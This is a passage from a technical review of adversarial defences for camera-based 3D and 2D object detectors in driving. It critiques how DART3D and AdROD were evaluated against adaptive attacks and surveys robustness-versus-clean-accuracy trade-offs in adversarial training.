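| Residual Trained | on | on |
| Residual Dispensed | off | on |
| Residual Concealed | on | off |

They ran six attacks in each scenario, at several points between epochs 30 and 140, and report that accuracy tends to improve from one row to the next. Because the last two scenarios are hard to achieve in practice, they mainly use Residual Trained, in which the attacker knows about the denoiser. This is a harder test than attacking the detector alone, as Liao and colleagues did in 2017.

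None of the four scenarios includes an attacker who knows that the switch is random and plans for both states. The paper doesn't mention averaging over the switch in these tests or in the main results.

The improvement is also weaker evidence about randomness than it seems. The detector is in the same state in Residual Trained and Residual Concealed, so the difference between them is the benefit of facing an attacker who overlooks the denoiser. Almost any pre-processing step has this benefit, which is why Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving such tests to an appendix. Residual Dispensed has no proper counterpart, because the same trained detector is never tested with its denoiser off against an attacker who assumes the denoiser is off. That test would show how much of the gain comes from the attacker's mistake and how much from removing the denoiser.

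It is also unclear whether the switch was active when Li and colleagues measured their main results. They write that the model can use the denoiser at random during testing, but Residual Trained describes a detector that uses it and an attacker who knows this. If the denoiser was always on, the AP (R40) of 8.00 on moderate cars under IDP does not depend on hiding anything from the attacker, and random switching was only a training technique. If the switch was active, an attack based on a single draw would have been tuned to the wrong state about half the time, so the score is probably too high.

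Averaging reduced ME-Net's accuracy by 36%. The same relative loss would take DART3D from 8.00 to about 5.1, close to the 4.93 of an adversarially trained GUPNet. This is only an illustration, because ME-Net is a classifier and has far more random states than DART3D.

DART3D's training may be a further weakness, because the algorithm computes the perturbation before it draws the random number. The perturbation therefore suits the detector's actual state only by coincidence, and it isn't chosen for the average over possible states either. Attackers can also target the denoiser. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) found that attacks on the full system could leave a pre-processed image with more unwanted noise than the adversarial image had contained.

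### Three steps and a budget of 3

The preprint gives no separate attack settings for its tests. If the tests used the training settings, every multi-step attack on DART3D had a budget of 3 grey levels and only three steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps in 2018.

Testing with four attacks does not make up for this. Tramèr and colleagues point out that PGD and its momentum variant are so similar that if one fails, the other probably will too. FGSM is useful mainly as a check for gradient masking, because it should never do more harm than an attack with several steps.

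This is one of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe. DART3D passes that check, but the preprint reports nothing on the other four:

| Sign of masked gradients | DART3D, moderate cars |
|---|---|
| One step does more harm than several | No: FGSM leaves 12.36, PGD 9.27, IDP 8.00 |
| Black-box attacks do more harm than white-box ones | Not tested |
| Random perturbations succeed where gradient attacks fail | Not tested |
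| A larger budget does no more harm | Not tested |
| An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy | Not tested |

The RESBev defence, which repairs a BEV detector's feature map, scored higher as the attack budget grew, so tests should include larger budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that black-box attacks that query the model repeatedly do badly against randomised defences because the model's outputs keep changing. A tester would need to hold the switch fixed first, or a good result could reflect the masking that the test was supposed to detect.

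The preprint also reports no tests with more steps, repeated random starts or AutoPGD, the stronger variant of PGD that Xie and colleagues used against DETR3D. More steps would probably lower the other four detectors' scores too, so DART3D might keep its lead, but averaging over the switch would lower only DART3D's score.

### AdROD generates new detectors for every frame

The most recent argument for randomness comes from 2D detection, where *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends a YOLO detector against printed patches that hide objects such as stop signs. AdROD can change the detectors for every camera frame, but the patch is fixed once it is on the sign, so the attacker needs one pattern that works on detectors that have not been created yet.

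AdROD feeds a random vector into small generator networks, which output changes to the base detector's weights. For a layer with weights $\Theta$, they produce two narrow matrices and add their product:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

Because the inner dimension of the product is only 4, the generators need to output 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536 for a layer of 256 × 256 weights. The same random vector determines how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image, and each generated detector learns to process its own shuffled version. Training uses only clean images.

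AdROD-I, the continuous mode, runs ten such detectors on every frame. It keeps their confident detections and up to ten less confident predictions, choosing those on which the detectors disagree most because a patch seldom fools all of them equally. It then merges these with the base detector's output. This takes about 13 times as long as running the base detector alone and reaches 5.4 frames per second on the vehicle computer used in the tests. AdROD-II runs the extra detectors only after a tracked object has abruptly vanished for three frames, and averages 13.9 frames per second under attack.

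An attack counts as successful if the detector misses the stop sign, misclassifies it or places its box badly. The SysAdv patch succeeded on 72.8% of stop-sign images against the undefended detector and 19.5% against AdROD-I. FTE, the most effective stop-sign patch in the comparison, succeeded on 85.1% and 21.8%. Outdoors, with a printed patch on a real sign, the average success rate was 2.5% against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. A detector adversarially trained on stop-sign patches did as well as AdROD-I against SysAdv on the stop-sign images, at 19.0%, but patches on cars still succeeded against it in 50 to 61% of cases, compared with 25 to 29% for AdROD-I.

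Random weights alone contributed little. With all detections from the ten models retained, the attack success rate was 61.3% with random weights alone, 49.8% with pixel shuffling alone, and 19.5% with both. This fits the two-state example, since randomness protects a detector only to the extent that its states respond differently to the same pattern.

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who know the whole system except the random vectors it will draw. These attackers optimised a patch on the base detector together with two or ten generated ones, averaging the loss over them. The table shows the success rate against AdROD-I, which was 19.5% for an attacker who knew only the base detector:

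| Attacker also knows | Two generated detectors | Ten generated detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights generated in the past | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| The generator | 25.7% | 15.3% |
| Both | 24.5% | 16.9% |

The highest success rate against AdROD, 25.7%, is far below the 72.8% against the undefended detector. Unlike DART3D, AdROD has been tested against an attack that averages over its randomness, and on these figures it holds up well.

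The last column gives reason for doubt, however, because with ten generated detectors the informed attacker did worse than the uninformed one, even though it could have used the uninformed attacker's patch. By Tramèr and colleagues' standard, this suggests that the attack was poorly suited to the defence. The same patches succeeded only 22 to 33% of the time against the undefended detector, so the optimisation struggled even against the easiest target. Wu and colleagues explain that a patch is harder to optimise when it has to fool more detectors, which is plausible for a small printed pattern. But they report neither the number of optimisation steps nor any restarts, so the attack may also have stopped too early.

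In their other adaptive attack, they also tried to make the generated detectors agree with one another, so that AdROD-I would not flag the hidden sign as disputed. This attack was less successful than the one without the extra goal at every setting they tested. Hiding the sign and making the detectors agree therefore conflict, but this adds little evidence of robustness, since an attacker would just drop the second goal.

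Wu and colleagues also measured the effect on driving in a simulator, where the vehicle began to stop once it had detected a sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. With AdROD-I, it missed no stops at speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. This stopping rule suits a randomised defence because occasional missed frames matter little, but these runs did not use any of the adaptive patches.

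AdROD's tests cover only 2D boxes, so the main gap for a 3D detector is depth. An attack that changed a car's estimated distance by several metres but left its 2D box in place would not have counted as a success.

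## What adversarial training costs on unperturbed images

Nearly all the images that a vehicle's cameras record are unperturbed, so a defence also has to justify what it costs in clean accuracy. Li and colleagues give clean scores for their four rival detectors under ordinary training and after adversarial training on IDP. These are the 2023 figures for cars on KITTI, in AP (R40), with the relative loss in brackets:

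| Detector | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUPNet | 22.70 → 18.54 (18%) | 16.44 → 13.60 (17%) | 13.67 → 10.22 (25%) |
| MonoDLE | 17.23 → 14.79 (14%) | 12.26 → 10.06 (18%) | 10.30 → 7.83 (24%) |
| MonoDDE | 23.41 → 19.01 (19%) | 16.31 → 13.43 (18%) | 13.31 → 10.37 (22%) |
| DID-M3D | 23.87 → 18.77 (21%) | 17.11 → 13.16 (23%) | 13.59 → 9.81 (28%) |
| DART3D | unknown → 19.70 | unknown → 14.91 | unknown → 12.02 |

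The four detectors lost 17 to 23% of their clean score on cars of moderate difficulty and 22 to 28% on hard ones, although the training perturbations changed no pixel by more than 3 grey levels. The hardened depth estimators from 2023 reportedly lost much less, though a later study disputes this.

Adversarial training lowered GUPNet's accuracy by 2.8 points on clean images and raised it by 6.0 points under PGD. Averaged over all of a vehicle's images, accuracy would improve only if an attacker perturbed more than about a third of them. Attacks would be far rarer than that in practice. The case for adversarial training therefore depends on attacked images mattering more than others, which is plausible because an attacker can choose the moments when an error does most harm.

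The loss figure for MonoDLE may be too low, because its score before adversarial training apparently comes from KITTI's test set. If the score after adversarial training comes from the validation set, it should be compared with Ma and colleagues' validation score of 13.66, which makes the loss 26%.

DART3D has the best clean scores of the five after adversarial training, but the preprint doesn't report clean scores for its detector under ordinary training, so its loss is unknown. Its score on moderate cars is 9% below GUPNet's under ordinary training and 13% below DID-M3D's. These are reasonable baselines, since DART3D borrows from both designs, but they may understate its loss. If its detector lost 17 to 23% like the others, it would have scored 18.0 to 19.4 under ordinary training, more than any of the other four. Training the detector once without attacks would show whether DART3D's method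 reduces clean accuracy less than standard adversarial training does or its detector was better from the start.

### Two arguments that robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

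$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.03$. One weak feature predicts the label correctly 51% of the time, but the average of all of them does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move each weak feature's mean from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature withstands the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1, but it is correct only 95% of the time.

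They prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean data can be at most 76% accurate under attack. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

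A monocular detector may work similarly, combining strong cues to distance, such as the height of a car's outline, with many faint ones in the image texture. If so, adversarial training would teach it to ignore the faint cues, making it less precise on clean images. This is only an analogy, and the theorem does not show that street scenes resemble the artificial task.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

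$$\mathcal{R}_{rob} = \mathcal{R}_{nat} + \mathcal{R}_{bdy}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{nat}$ is the share of examples the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{bdy}$ is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across its decision boundary.

They illustrate the conflict with a line divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on unperturbed points, but an attacker can move any point into the next stripe, so the classifier's error under attack is 100%. A classifier that labels every point "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

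Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\| \le \epsilon} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(X)$ is a score whose sign gives the predicted class, $Y$ is the true label, and $\phi$ is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows. The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second term, which does not use the label, penalises disagreement between the outputs on the clean and attacked images. A large $\lambda$ makes the second term almost constant, so training concentrates on clean accuracy, while a small $\lambda$ favours robustness. Standard adversarial training has no such weight because it only compares the output on the attacked image with the label.

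### Limited data and training methods as causes

Both examples put the two classes within the attacker's reach of each other. If images of different classes always differ by more than twice the budget, a classifier that makes neither kind of error exists, and any loss of accuracy on unperturbed images comes from failing to find it. One possible reason is too little data, as Tsipras and colleagues cite a 2018 result that robust training may need more data than ordinary training.

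*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a remedy called *robust self-training*, which adds training images labelled by an ordinarily trained model. In the version based on TRADES, the new model must match the ordinary model's output on these images, with and without an attack. Cheng and colleagues' supervised baseline for depth estimators uses a similar idea and barely raised Monodepth2's clean error.

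Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy when training data is scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found this effect most clearly on handwritten digits, and as they added data, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy instead. Detectors evaluated on the KITTI validation set are usually trained on 3,712 images, which is few by the standards of image classification. The four detectors still lost accuracy, so any benefit from scarce data was too small to offset the loss.

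*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that the training method itself lowers clean accuracy in part without improving robustness. The study examined images that a classifier gets right but that an attack can change to another class with a tenth of the usual perturbation size. Reducing the training perturbation on these borderline images hardly affected the final robustness, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Weaker perturbations on the remaining images did reduce robustness. These experiments used small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), not road scenes.

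### Depth as a regression problem

A depth estimate is a number, not a class, but its error can still be divided into natural and boundary error once a tolerance defines what counts as correct. KITTI's tolerance for a car seen from behind is about 0.69 m. If the clean estimate is 0.5 m too far and an attack adds 0.3 m, the estimate goes from correct to wrong, which is a boundary error. The theorem about weak features does not carry over directly, because it assumes two classes and a particular distribution.

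A rough calculation suggests that the trade-off is avoidable for many cars. When an edge moves by a fraction of a pixel, the pixel on that edge changes by about the same fraction of the contrast across the edge. At a contrast of 100 grey levels, a perturbation budget of 3 grey levels therefore allows a change equivalent to a shift of 0.03 pixels. Shifting the top and bottom edges of a car outward by this amount each changes its height by 0.06 pixels, and its estimated distance at 40 m by 9 cm. At a contrast of only 10 levels, the same budget allows a height change of 0.6 pixels, which changes the estimated distance by 0.9 m and exceeds the tolerance. An estimate can thus be both precise and robust for a clearly outlined car, but perhaps not for a dark car in shadow.

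The tolerance also magnifies a small loss of precision. Suppose that depth errors follow a normal distribution and that adversarial training raises their standard deviation by 20%:

| Car | Standard deviation | Share within 0.69 m |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.30 → 0.36 m | 98% → 94% |
| Far | 1.00 → 1.20 m | 51% → 43% |

Correct placements fall by 15% for the far cars and 3.5% for the near ones, although precision falls equally for both. This may be why all four detectors lost the largest share of their AP on hard cars, which include smaller and more heavily hidden ones. Each misplaced box also lowers AP twice, because it is a false detection and leaves a real car undetected. A 17 to 23% loss in AP could therefore come from placing roughly 9 to 12% fewer cars correctly.

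A TRADES loss for depth could take this form, where $\hat z$ is the estimated depth and $z$ the true one:

$$|\hat z(x) - z| + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} |\hat z(x+\delta) - \hat z(x)|$$

A detector that placed every car at the same distance would satisfy the second term on its own, as would the classifier that always outputs "positive", so the weight matters as much here as in classification. Li and colleagues cite TRADES and argue that such methods may not suit monocular detection because a single image lacks depth information, but they do not test this claim.

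### Mixed images, varied budgets and the TRADES weight

DART3D trains only on perturbed images, so mixing in clean ones is an obvious way to reduce its loss of clean accuracy. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier on batches in which half the images were clean. It lost little clean accuracy but stayed weak against multi-step attacks. Tsipras and colleagues also included clean images in their batches, and clean accuracy still fell as they strengthened the training attack. Mixing can reduce the loss, but it is unclear how much robustness would remain.

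Lowering the training budget has a more predictable effect. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same classifier with different budgets and methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and under 20-step PGD with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 2 | PGD, 4 | PGD, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
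| Ordinary | 95.09 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| PGD, budget 1 | 93.09 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| PGD, budget 2 | 91.11 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| PGD, budget 4 | 88.51 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 84.07 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| PGD, varied budgets | 87.59 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 |
| TRADES, more robust setting | 81.92 | 73.51 | 62.89 | 41.50 |
| TRADES, more accurate setting | 91.49 | 27.58 | 10.27 | 3.31 |
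| TCN, set to 8 | 87.44 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |

Training with a budget of 2 instead of 8 recovered 7 points of clean accuracy. It also protected better against attacks of size 2, but much worse against attacks of size 8. A developer who expects only weak attacks therefore loses clean accuracy for unnecessary robustness by training on strong ones.

Compared with a fixed perturbation budget of 8, drawing the budget at random for each example raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by 3.9. An intermediate fixed budget would probably do only slightly worse.

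The two TRADES settings show how badly a weight can be chosen. The more accurate one had almost the same clean score as PGD training with a budget of 2, but kept 3.31% under the strongest attack, where PGD training kept 28.68%. Intermediate weights might do better. (Hou and Liu's $\lambda$ appears to run in the opposite direction to the one in the formula above, with larger values favouring robustness.)

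Their own method, TCN, adds a small network that rescales the classifier's features for a chosen attack strength. With the setting fixed at 8, TCN beat ordinary PGD training at that budget on clean images and under every attack in the table. When they matched the setting to the actual attack strength, clean accuracy rose to 93.85%. That strength would be unknown in a vehicle, and with the setting at zero, accuracy under the strongest attack fell to 11.68%.

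These percentages don't predict how much accuracy a 3D detector will lose. PGD training with a budget of 4 reduced the classifier's clean accuracy by 7% on CIFAR-10 but by 19% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The monocular detectors lost close to 19% at a budget of 3, so adversarial training may reduce accuracy more on harder tasks.

### Reducing the perturbation on borderline images

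Wang and colleagues turned their finding about borderline images into a training method called RAAT. It gives those images a smaller, fixed perturbation and adds a loss that makes predictions change consistently between two altered versions of the same image. These are its 2026 results with the smaller of their two main classifiers, averaged over three runs and given in percent. AutoAttack had a budget of 8:

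| Dataset | Standard, clean | RAAT, clean | Standard, AutoAttack | RAAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92 | 83.69 | 46.74 | 47.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56 | 58.53 | 25.02 | 25.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 46.32 | 46.77 | 17.07 | 17.88 |

RAAT improved both clean and attacked accuracy on all three datasets, which supports the view that some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. However, it raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.0 points, while the full loss on CIFAR-10 was about 11 points in Hou and Liu's results. A second version, RAAT++, was more robust to several attacks but scored only 79.70% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the model with the best clean accuracy is not always the most robust.

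All of this work concerns classification. The closest equivalent in 3D detection would be cars whose boxes barely meet the overlap threshold, many of them distant. One image can contain both a distant car and an easy one nearby, so a detector would need a different perturbation limit around each car. Weaker perturbations might preserve the precision needed for the distant car's box, but they could leave its depth estimate unprotected.

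### Adversarial augmentation for higher clean accuracy

Some developers use adversarial perturbations to improve clean accuracy rather than to resist attacks. *Boosting 3D Object Detection with Adversarial Adaptive Data Augmentation Strategy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR. Its method, AADA, finds a perturbation of the camera image that changes the image features, then trains the network to keep those features stable. It needs no labels for this step and leaves the LiDAR data unperturbed.

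On nuScenes-mini, a subset with ten scenes, AADA raised BEVFusion's mAP from 0.481 to 0.496 and its NDS from 0.529 to 0.533. On KITTI, it raised the average score of MVXNet, another camera-and-LiDAR detector, from 64.1 to 64.9. At KITTI's moderate difficulty level, the score rose by 0.1 points for cars and 2.6 for cyclists.

The nuScenes gain is uncertain. Plain Gaussian noise achieved more than half of the improvement, with an mAP of 0.490, and PGD augmentation reached 0.502 with about twice AADA's training time. AADA's mAP ranged from 0.479 to 0.493 across the other perturbation settings, so the reported score is the best of several on the same small validation set. Even at the best setting, car AP fell from 89.2 to 88.3.

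A small gain on ten scenes would fit Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can help when data are scarce. But both detectors also used LiDAR, and the study reports no tests under attack, so the gain does not show that a camera-only detector can become robust without losing clean accuracy.

### Why the clean loss has to be equal

A method can look more robust merely because its developers accepted a larger drop in accuracy on unperturbed images. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) avoided this in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* by setting a limit on that drop before their experiments. Their models work out where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar image in a database with known locations. Accuracy is the share of photographs whose top match is correct.

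Their method, ARAFT, fine-tunes an existing model on attacked photographs while keeping its internal representation of each photograph close to the original model's representation of the clean version. They call this restriction an anchor. Their baseline, plain adversarial training, has no anchor and uses a simpler ranking loss. Both methods also train on clean images.

They tested each model every three epochs, on clean photographs and under PGD with budgets of 2 and 4 grey levels. For each allowed clean loss, they then kept the version with the highest average score under the two attacks. These are the scores on the validation set for two place-recognition models, SuperVLAD and BoQ:

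| Allowed clean loss | SuperVLAD, plain | SuperVLAD, ARAFT | BoQ, plain | BoQ, ARAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0 | 47.3 | 0.0 | 55.3 |
| 10 points | 21.7 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| No limit | 56.1 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 55.3 |

With no limit on the loss of clean accuracy, plain adversarial training is the most robust on both models. When the loss is limited to 10 points, it is half as robust as ARAFT, and no trained version of it meets a 5-point limit. It overtakes ARAFT only after losing 13 to 14 points, about three times as much as ARAFT loses. A table that reported only the most robust version of each method would have hidden ARAFT's advantage at smaller losses.

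To separate the effect of adversarial training from that of further training, Kira and colleagues also trained SuperVLAD for the same time without attacks. This "clean twin" lost 2.8 points on the MSLS test set and 6.5 on Nordland, which contains large seasonal changes. ARAFT lost 9.4 and 17.0 points on the same sets, so roughly a third of its loss came from fine-tuning alone.

The losses on those test sets also show that a limit set on validation data may not hold elsewhere. ARAFT's clean loss was 4.6 points in validation but 21 points on SPED, a test set with strong changes in lighting and season. A detector adversarially trained on KITTI's daytime streets could similarly lose much more accuracy at night or in another city.

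### An equal-loss plot for 3D detectors

For a 3D detector, such a plot would show the loss in clean AP on one axis and AP under attack on the other. The baseline must be the same detector with ordinary training, evaluated on the same images. DART3D does not report that score, so its published results cannot be plotted.

The limit on lost accuracy should be a percentage of the original score, because 5 points would be almost a third of GUPNet's 16.44. Limits of 5, 10 and 20% would allow GUPNet to lose 0.8, 1.6 and 3.3 points. On the published figures, none of the four rivals would meet the 10% limit, and DID-M3D would also fail the 20% limit.

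Each method needs several versions that differ in the training budget, the share of clean images and when training stops. Researchers can get many of these without retraining by testing versions saved during one run, as Kira and colleagues did. Repeated runs are still necessary because a limit of 0.8 points is smaller than some of the unexplained differences in DART3D's results. Researchers must also use separate images to choose a version and to report its results, which on KITTI would mean dividing the validation images.

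DART3D's clean and attacked scores are comparable only if its denoiser follows the same rule in both tests, so if it switches on at random under attack, it should also do so on clean images. Measuring depth error in metres for near and distant cars would show whether a lower AP reflects a general loss of precision or a few cars that narrowly miss the matching threshold.

A smaller first experiment could train DART3D's detector without attacks, to measure how much clean accuracy it loses through adversarial training. It could also train GUPNet with a perturbation budget of 1 or 2, which might raise its clean score from 13.60 towards DART3D's 14.91. This would probably make GUPNet less robust, so DART3D's lead could widen when the two are compared at equal clean scores. The score of DART3D's detector trained without attacks would then show how much of that lead comes from the defence and how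 much from a better detector.
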